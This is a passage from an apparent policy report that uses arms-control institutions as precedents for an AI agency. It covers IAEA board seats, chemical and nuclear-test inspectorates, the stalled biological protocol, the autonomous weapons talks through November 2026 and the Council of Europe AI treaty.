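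Fear of losing ground explains the long negotiation better than it explains the slow acceptance of the amendment. Under the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999), Latin America would exchange one of its five elected seats for a second designated one and share a floating seat with Eastern Europe, so its proportion of the board would probably shrink. Yet nine Latin American countries have accepted the amendment, compared with only eight in Africa, which would go from five guaranteed seats to seven. Egypt, Nigeria and Bangladesh, which sponsored the 1977 request, have not accepted it, and neither have the United States, Russia, China and India. Mayhew suspects fatigue or even indifference. That seems plausible, because a government has to take the amendment through its own procedures for a seat it may hold only once in a decade or two.

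Members already on the board also lose nothing by waiting, since the old composition stays in place until the new one takes effect. The United States has defended the amendment as "the appropriate process" for changing the board but has not accepted it. Meanwhile, the board has become less representative. It seated 23 of the agency's roughly 60 member states in 1957 and now seats 35 of about 180.

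Even 120 acceptances would not be enough without the list of areas. The list needs 90 per cent approval, so four votes against it on a full board of 35 would block it. Mayhew asked several governments whether anyone had drafted such a list. Some told him that even having one would be politically untouchable, and others that there were several.

Without a list, the area groups decide whom to admit, and they have no duty to admit anyone. In practice, a state outside every group cannot be elected. In 2023 there were seventeen of these "arealess" states. Their complaint differs from that of African states, which have to wait for a turn on the board but can expect one.

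### Kazakhstan forces the issue in 2025

Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer of uranium, had been trying since 2009 to join the Far East group. The group has one elected seat of its own and a share in a floating one, so a new member could lengthen the others' wait for a seat. South Korea's president signed a statement in 2024 supporting Kazakhstan's admission, but only if it did not affect South Korea's own "status in the IAEA Board of Governors", according to the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025).

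In June 2025, Kazakhstan used the same paper to reserve the right to nominate itself. Shortly before the General Conference that September, it announced that it would run against the Philippines, whose turn it was. This threatened the custom of groups settling their candidates in private, and some delegations feared that the dispute would disrupt the whole meeting. Delegations negotiated on the conference floor and agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the group unless somebody objected before the board met in November.

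The conference elected the Philippines on 19 September (IAEA, 2025). Kazakhstan joined the group on 21 November. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025) lists eight members of the group, and Kyrgyzstan is not among them. Four other countries had also joined groups since 2023, which left twelve without one. Membership allowed Kazakhstan to seek a seat but did not guarantee one, and it was not among the eleven states elected in September 2026 (Yicai, *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026).

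One government's threat of a contested election achieved more in three months than sixteen years of applications had. The method would be hard to repeat because it worked only where a single group could admit Kazakhstan without amending anything. Israel, for instance, would face much stronger opposition in its own region.

### What "most advanced" settles and what it leaves open

Most of the disputes since 1977 have been over elected seats, so the capability test did not cause all of them. The test has lasted well in some ways. The drafters named no countries for the "most advanced" seats, and members could later make room for China by changing a single number. The raw-material category, for which the drafters had named four countries, was gone within sixteen years.

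The wording also gives a state an argument for staying when others want to remove it, though it cannot guarantee the seat. South Africa had held a designated seat since the first board. In September 1976, the General Conference passed a resolution that South Africa saw as an attempt to influence the designations. South Africa's delegate answered that nuclear advancement and location were the "sole criteria". The IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) warns that the agency could ignore its statute "only at the risk of its own destruction". The argument failed, and in June 1977 the board designated Egypt in South Africa's place. Other African states also kept South Africa out of their group until apartheid ended. When the board designated Russia and other members in June 2026, the European Union called it unacceptable that a board member was violating Ukraine's sovereignty.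 But the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) acknowledges that the decision rested on the statute.

The wording leaves open who measures advancement and how. The outgoing board decides, and its members include the states whose places are in question. Iran has attacked the result since 2015 as "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". As more countries built reactors, their governments asked for recognition. West Germany and Italy got it in 1973 through a general enlargement of the board. Spain wanted to give designated seats to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency had checked. That would have met Egypt's old demand for proof, but members never adopted it. The 1999 amendment would keep the words "most advanced" and fix the number of designated seats for each area, so a country that advanced technically could displace only another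 from its own area.

Founders of an AI agency could use similar wording to give the United States and China seats without naming them, and they would probably agree on it sooner than on a list. But the benefit would be shorter-lived, because the order of countries below the top two may change within a few years, and even the IAEA's quickest amendment took nearly sixteen months to enter into force after the General Conference approved it.

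## Three attempts to create weapons inspectorates: chemical, nuclear-test and biological

The IAEA acquired its widest inspection powers decades after its founding. For chemical weapons, nuclear tests and biological weapons, governments tried to give a new body such powers from the start. The chemical inspectorate opened in 1997 and now carries out about two hundred industrial inspections a year. The nuclear-test organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors but cannot send inspectors, because its treaty is not in force. Governments never created the biological inspectorate. Diplomats negotiated all three agreements in Geneva under a consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why the results differ.

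### Seventeen years to a chemical inspectorate

Governments had discussed a complete ban on chemical weapons since 1961, but they did not form the first working group in Geneva until 17 March 1980, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Its parent forum, soon renamed the Conference on Disarmament, had about forty member states. They began negotiating under a formal mandate only in 1983, according to the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), in which the chairman of the talks defended his final draft.

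The talks sped up after the United States presented a draft treaty in 1984, and again late in the decade because of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq War, as EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* recounts. In 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep a small stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. By June 1992 so few disputes remained that the chairman, Adolf von Wagner of Germany, could write the missing passages himself. The conference reached agreement on 3 September, according to Spring's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1992), a hostile assessment from that month. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force, which it did on 29 April 1997.

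Negotiators argued hardest over challenge inspections, in which one member sends inspectors to a site it finds suspicious in another member's territory. The United States had proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials gave more thought to having foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, and by 1991 the United States wanted weaker inspections. Some delegations wanted to give the inspected state a few hours to prepare, others wanted 144 hours, and one suggestion was six months. One proposal would have limited inspectors to flying over the site in exceptional cases.

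Negotiators also disagreed about who could stop an inspection. Some wanted the organisation's staff to carry out every request, while others wanted each inspection to need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the organisation's governing board. Under the final text, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote within twelve hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the accused state nor its accuser may vote.

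The inspected state has other protections. It can keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land in the country. Under "managed access", it can then cover equipment or close rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The council reviews the inspectors' report afterwards but does not have to issue a verdict, because some delegations feared that governments would publicly exploit one.

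### Seats for regions and for industry

Because the council could stop inspections, states cared who sat on it. At the start of 1992, most delegations wanted about thirty members. They could satisfy all the regions only by adding seats, so the June draft had forty. The final text has forty-one, with the added seat alternating between two regions.

| Region | Seats | Of these, for states with the largest chemical industries |
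|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | None |

The sixteen industrial seats resemble the "most advanced" seats on the IAEA's board, but the drafters applied lessons learned since 1956. The convention measures a country's chemical industry by internationally published data, which leaves less room to argue about who qualifies. Each regional group proposes its own members, whereas at the IAEA the outgoing board chooses. The groups follow the industrial ranking only "as a rule" and may consider other regional factors, because only some of them were willing to give their big producers near-permanent seats.

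This flexibility makes the seats less secure. In November 2023 Russia lost its place on the council for the first time, when members elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania to Eastern European seats. The IAEA's board has continued to designate Russia.

### What the chemical industry gained

Most of the sites the inspectors would visit belonged to companies making ordinary products such as pesticides, plastics and medicines. The extreme positions in the negotiations were thorough checks on a few dangerous chemicals, which negotiators called "deep and narrow", and light checks on much of the industry, which they called "broad and shallow". They settled on a sliding scale, in which inspectors look most closely at the few plants that handle warfare agents, then at plants that handle chemicals on two lists of substances that could go into weapons. Other plants come under the convention only if they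 produce more than a set amount, such as 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Inspections of these plants could not begin until the convention's fourth year.

Companies helped design this system. Their associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and several firms opened plants for trial inspections. The rules reflect their concerns. For example, a company declares its whole site, but a routine inspection concentrates on the relevant plant within it, and a separate annex protects confidential information.

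Trade gave companies a more direct reason to support the convention. Its preamble includes a promise to promote free trade in chemicals, and members may not trade some of the listed chemicals with countries outside the convention. American manufacturers estimated that they could lose up to 600 million dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. Developing countries wanted industrial states to lift export controls on chemicals. The chairman promised them that members would not maintain restrictions "inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the convention, which each side could interpret in its own way.

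Russia also needed a concession. In February 1992 its foreign minister told the conference that Russia would struggle to destroy its weapons within ten years and wanted to convert some of the factories that had made them. The chairman kept the ten-year deadline but allowed a slower start, a possible extension and, in cases of compelling need, conversion under strict inspection. He thought other states would not accept a simple extension to fifteen years. Destroying the weapons ultimately took 26 years, and the United States was the last to finish.

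### An inspection that no state has requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has 193 members. OPCW (2025) reports that by July 2023 its staff had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, including more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category. The staff carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024.

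No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested an inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. Preparations were also incomplete, as 51 members had not named the points of entry where a team could arrive. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure this effect.

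States have used less confrontational methods. OPCW teams have gone to Syria, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and elsewhere on missions arranged case by case. In 2018 the OPCW's plenary voted to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017 (Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*). In March 2026 France and other members jointly requested clarification, another mild procedure, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

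A lack of money can limit the chemical weapons watchdog more than votes do. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros, largely because the United States had not paid. It may have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria.

### A test ban negotiated in under three years

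The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions in January 1994 and had a nearly final text by August 1996. Several things helped. Much of the technical design already existed because scientists from many countries had been working on exchanging earthquake data since 1976. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom had already stopped testing. In 1995, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely and agreed to finish the test ban by 1996.

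Inspection was easier to accept for nuclear tests because most of the checking happens at a distance. Sensors in other countries can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion. Inspectors need to enter a country only to find out whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test, and states made these inspections harder to start than those under the chemical convention. At least 30 of the planned council's 51 members must vote for an inspection before it can begin, a threshold China secured late in the talks. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless the council agrees to stop it.

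India refused the treaty in June 1996. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it complained that they could go on improving their weapons in laboratories without explosions. It also objected to the clause that kept the treaty from entering into force until India ratified it, because India had already said it would not join. The conference could adopt the text only by consensus, and India blocked it in August.

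Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. Unlike the Assembly's 1948 vote on atomic energy, this vote produced a treaty that states could sign.

The text that moved to New York still contained the clause India objected to, which requires 44 states to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Negotiators chose reactors as the criterion because it covered every state able to build a bomb without calling any of them a nuclear power. Russia, China and the United Kingdom in particular did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. Their insistence made the treaty more valuable if it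 ever took effect, but also much less likely to do so.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and some of the other states have tied their decision to the American one. Indonesia was the last of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). The treaty has 178 ratifications worldwide, according to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 required states have ratified.

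### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

In November 1996, without waiting for the missing states, the test-ban treaty's signatories passed a resolution setting up a preparatory commission in Vienna. Its official task was to have the verification system ready for when the treaty took effect. The treaty has still not taken effect, so the commission has run the system for almost thirty years. Signatories fund it according to an agreed scale.

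The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine tenths of them are working. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, some detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna analyses the data and sends it to the signatories. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

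The nuclear-test-ban commission shows that a provisional body can do more than prepare, as long as it asks little of the states that host its stations. A host country reveals few secrets and receives data from the rest of the network. Even Russia, which revoked its ratification, said it would keep its stations running. But the commission has no power to order an inspection, and the treaty's executive council does not yet exist. If the sensors detected an ambiguous event at a test site, signatories could study the data and ask questions, but nobody could force the country to let inspectors in.

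### The biological protocol of 1995 to 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it did not provide for inspectors, so states did not have to negotiate their powers. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the veto applies. The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* notes that several states regretted what was missing as soon as the negotiations closed in September 1971. Their regrets were justified, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted in 1992.

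In January 1995 an Ad Hoc Group, open to all members of the convention, began negotiating a protocol to add verification. Its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had brokered the compromise over seats on the chemical council, and he later ran the test-ban commission. In March 2001 he put forward a complete draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, including those working on defence against biological weapons. A new organisation would have routinely visited some of these sites, asked about gaps in the declarations and investigated suspected violations.

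The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no redrafting could make the approach work. Its delegation gave three main reasons:

- **Business secrets.** A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or a method of growing it, and a visitor could learn a lot from one sample or a look at the equipment.
- **Defence secrets.** Declarations and visits could show an enemy which diseases American troops were protected against and which they were not.
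- **Doubtful detection.** The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity in days and then clean up, so inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat.

These objections are hard to satisfy together, because inspectors who see more will detect more but also learn more secrets. Supporters answered that the draft let the host decide how much routine visitors saw, and that the aim was to make cheating riskier and more expensive, since no system could catch every violation. This was a fair reply on business secrets, but in making it they conceded much of the American point about detection. The worry about defence secrets was also real. In September 2001 American newspapers reported that the government had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Both projects were for defence,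 but inspectors might have seen them as offensive work.

Other governments, including China, Russia and Iran, had wanted changes to the draft, though most American allies were ready to go on negotiating. The negotiating group could not even agree on a report of its work. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members' review conference adjourned for a year. Australia had taken the test ban to the General Assembly, but nobody did the same with the protocol. A vote there could have adopted the text, but without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, a biological inspectorate would have had much less to inspect.

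### The biological talks in 2026

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026). The working group also decides by consensus.

By late August 2026, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress because no passage is final until they accept the whole document. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. The chairman had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and whether the new bodies would themselves need consensus to act.

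Even a successful report would only set up one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, not create inspectors. A further working group would discuss verification. The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference called the two bodies a "first step" towards the institutions the convention lacks, and warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

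The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a message that day, the UN Secretary-General reminded members that the convention still gave them no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The researchers Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine (2025), think a stronger convention is unlikely soon, but argue that it would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

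### Why governments accepted chemical inspectors

The physical differences between the weapons matter, because a militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes and needs a large plant, while a biological one can start from a vial. But governments accepted the chemical convention without proof that inspectors would find hidden weapons. The convention's main tool for finding them, the challenge inspection, had never been used when they ratified, and it still has not been.

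Interests probably mattered more. Congress had ordered the US Army in 1985 to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so foreign inspectors would mainly watch the army carry out that order. Under the 2001 biological protocol, inspectors would have visited defence laboratories that the United States was keeping and wanted to protect. Chemical manufacturers also stood to lose export markets if their country stayed out of the chemical treaty, while drug companies faced no comparable loss if theirs stayed out of the biological protocol. Drug companies guard their methods, as do AI developers, who would probably weigh an inspectorate in the same way.

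Political conditions also changed, and their effect cannot be separated from that of the other factors. Negotiators finished the chemical weapons treaty just after the Cold War, when Moscow and Washington were cooperating. By 2001 the US government distrusted arms control treaties in general.

The ratification rules had a clearer effect. Any 65 states could bring the chemical convention into force, so a reluctant country could stay out but not block it. By late 1996 enough states had ratified to fix the starting date, and the US administration warned the Senate that a country that ratified late would have no seat on the first Executive Council and no citizens among the inspectors. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Russia ratified in November. The test-ban treaty puts no such pressure on the nine states whose ratification it still needs,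 because its council cannot meet until they have all ratified.

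## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks before a decision to draft rules

Governments agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a person intervening. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they decided to start drafting an "instrument", a word that can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The ratification disputes over chemical weapons and nuclear tests came later in the process, after governments had a finished treaty text.

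The text under discussion would have left each government to check its own weapons, without an inspectorate, so the military powers that resisted it were objecting only to the rules.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols that ban or limit particular weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the treaty has 128 members and works by consensus. Even so, members banned blinding lasers in 1995, tightened the limits on landmines in 1996 and agreed in 2003 on how to clear unexploded munitions. But they have not restricted another type of weapon since 1996.

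### Five mandates in thirteen years

| Year | What members asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A meeting "to discuss the questions" | Informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
| 2016 | A formal expert group | First session in 2017, guiding principles in 2019 |
| 2021 | "Possible measures" | Ten more days of talks in 2022 |
| 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument" | A report in September 2026 |
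| 2026 | "An instrument" | A report due in 2028 |

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the first mandate allowed only an informal exchange of views. The formal expert group, open to all members, planned to hold its first session in August 2017, but governments had not paid their dues, so it met that November instead.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles mention "human-machine interaction" where many states had wanted human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session at which both countries objected to naming human control as a critical issue.

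Supporters of a treaty hoped for a negotiating mandate at the review conference of December 2021. They got another year of discussion, which Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called "shockingly short" of what was needed. The 2023 mandate finally mentioned an instrument, but the experts were to formulate its elements "without prejudging its nature". In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch diplomat described this as "a carefully crafted formula". Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted no new law could both accept it.

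The group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, then put forward a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. The experts had only ten formal meeting days a year to work on it. During one week in March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of this text rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

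### How a state can delay without refusing

A government can reasonably ask what rules would apply to before agreeing to them. A wide definition of autonomous weapons would include missile defences that navies have used for decades, and a narrow one would leave out almost everything that armies are developing. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

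The members did not agree on a working description of an autonomous weapon until September 2026. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes one as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. An American delegate said that agreement on a description had "long eluded us", at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

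Human control raises a similar difficulty, because almost every government supports it in principle but they disagree about what it requires. Russia told the same meeting that human control was important for obeying the law, but that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. A rule that each state interprets for itself hardly constrains any of them. American officials have long preferred the term human "judgment", which a commander can exercise when planning a mission, while "control" suggests that somebody supervises the attack. The final report uses both "judgment" and "control".

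These difficulties are real, and some of the governments that raised them surely wanted answers. But a government can ask for more time either because it wants a clear rule or because it wants no rule at all, and when decisions require consensus, it doesn't have to disclose its reason.

The group also treated nothing as agreed until everything was, so a state could accept a passage for two years and remove it on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia did this in September 2026. In a closed meeting, they had the text stripped of requirements that the weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", that states consider ethics when using them, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and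 smaller delegations could not keep up. The amendments took about fifteen hours, according to *РФ і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026).

Brazil's delegate complained afterwards that reliability and predictability had been in every previous version of the text. Brazil and the others still accepted the report, since rejecting it would have left them with nothing to show for three years of work.

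The American government had a reason to avoid commitments at that moment, because it was revising its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Tan notes that the directive contained several provisions resembling those deleted in Geneva. An international text with similar provisions would have made them harder to drop from the directive.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

A few days after adopting the report, the members discussed what to do next. Russia said that existing law was enough and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to follow the laws of war. It wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion.

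The United States did not rule out an instrument. It asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions, because the experts had not had time to agree on matters such as when a state should review a modified weapon. It also wanted governments to voluntarily share information about their own practice.

India, too, wanted the group to have "sufficient time" to continue deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states "inhabit different security realities". China supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether that mandate should be to negotiate.

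On the other side, Brazil said that simply continuing the discussions was "not an acceptable outcome", and Austria said that another such mandate would not solve any outstanding issue. The week before, Brazil had spoken for 47 states and Algeria for the convention's African members. Ireland said these statements showed that a majority of members wanted negotiations.

Much of the disagreement was over the order of work. The United States wanted experts to clarify legal and technical questions in more detail first, while the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, replied that states "can and should" resolve them during negotiations. Either order could work in principle, but the American one would suit a government in no hurry, because new technology keeps producing new questions.

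Some governments stood between the two camps. France was willing to negotiate but said it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Singapore said it also hoped for binding rules, but argued that a "premature" treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

### The night of 20 to 21 November 2026

In October, fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

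The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reports by Politico and NPR that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

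A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
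- On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what this was.
- During the night, the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.
- At about two in the morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would bind.
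- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, but it was also convenient, because other delegations could not argue with officials in Moscow. Russia could accept a conference that decided nothing, but Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria could not. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they softened their position for fear of leaving empty-handed. The consensus rule allowed Russia to refuse a text, so the majority rewrote the text until Russia would accept it.

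Russia's objections also meant that other states did not have to object themselves. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Nobody can know how many of them would have blocked a negotiating mandate if Russia had agreed to it.

In the decision, the members committed to drafting an instrument under international humanitarian law and asked the expert group to report in 2028. They did not settle whether the instrument will be binding, ban any weapon, or add anything to existing law. They will have to settle these questions by consensus, so any member can block the result again.

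Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" while admitting that it could be seen as falling short. The mandate goes further than the last one because the group must now draft the instrument itself. But it uses the verb "elaborate", as did the 2021 mandate, which led to more talks. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

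### Leaving the consensus forum

Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can try to get around an objection by proposing a new protocol. If a majority of members agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 and counts 66 members that were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. That is only one more than required, and some of the 66 might not want to force a conference on Russia. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which they adopted by consensus, so a majority could probably start negotiations but might not be able to adopt the resulting protocol over an objection.

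At the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, the treaty's supporters have won easily:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Assembly committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia opposed all three resolutions. India voted against the first and abstained on the second. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. None of the resolutions started a negotiation. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. The Assembly could call a treaty conference that decides by majority, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. It could also adopt a text blocked in the consensus forum, as it did with the nuclear test ban after India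 objected, but no such text exists yet for autonomous weapons.

Governments have also negotiated bans outside the convention, on landmines and cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs). After the convention's members agreed in 1996 only to limit landmines, Canada invited governments that October to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. The negotiating rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the ban in December 1997. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, after the convention's members had failed to agree on a negotiating mandate, and 94 states signed the resulting treaty in December 2008.

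Both treaties took less than two years, but the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. The landmine treaty still influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States, for example, largely stopped using and exporting landmines for many years, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia's absence proved more serious. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack and did not want to give up a weapon that Russia could use against them.

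Governments disagree about whether to take this route for autonomous weapons. Russia said in September that discussing them elsewhere would be "counterproductive", and South Korea and India warned against fragmenting the rules. These warnings would be more persuasive if Russia had been willing to negotiate inside the convention. South Africa's objection is harder to dismiss, because it wanted a negotiating mandate but still advised against moving, arguing that separate forums would deepen divisions. Stop Killer Robots considers the forum less important than starting negotiations. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about rules would have to seek them outside the convention.

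The precedents suggest that a separate treaty would be quick to negotiate, but they give less reason to expect it to work. Landmines were old, cheap weapons with visible victims, and many armies could do without them. Autonomous weapons are new, and the leading military powers are investing heavily in them. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell who was breaking a ban, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software.

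A treaty of this kind may still change what countries that have not joined do, through public pressure or the choices of arms companies and allies. An inspectorate founded in the same way would be much weaker, because its staff could enter only the countries that had joined. The landmine treaty allows members to send fact-finding missions to one another's territory, but they have never used that power, and it does not extend to Russia, China or the United States.

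## The Council of Europe's AI treaty: binding rules with a weak supervisory body

In 2019, the year the autonomous weapons experts settled for eleven non-binding principles, the Council of Europe started work on a binding treaty about civilian AI. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. By late October 2026 the treaty had one of the five ratifications it needs to take effect, so it does not bind anyone yet and its supervisory body has not been set up.

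The treaty mostly applies existing human rights obligations to AI. For example, governments must assess the risks that AI systems pose to people's rights, and must give people enough information to contest a decision that relied on one. Governments would supervise compliance mainly at home, without international inspectors.

### Five years from the first committee to the first signatures

The Council's ministers set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. In December 2020 the committee concluded that binding rules would usefully add to existing voluntary principles, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on documents and seven interviews. A new Committee on AI, chaired by the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, took over in 2022 to draft the text. Negotiators knew from the start that the result would be binding.

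The talks nevertheless began slowly. The EU was still passing its own AI Act, and the European Commission, which negotiates for the EU's 27 members, did not want a treaty that contradicted it. The Commission deliberately held up the negotiations until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining started only in the spring of 2023. The committee finished the text in March 2024, the ministers adopted it on 17 May, and governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September.

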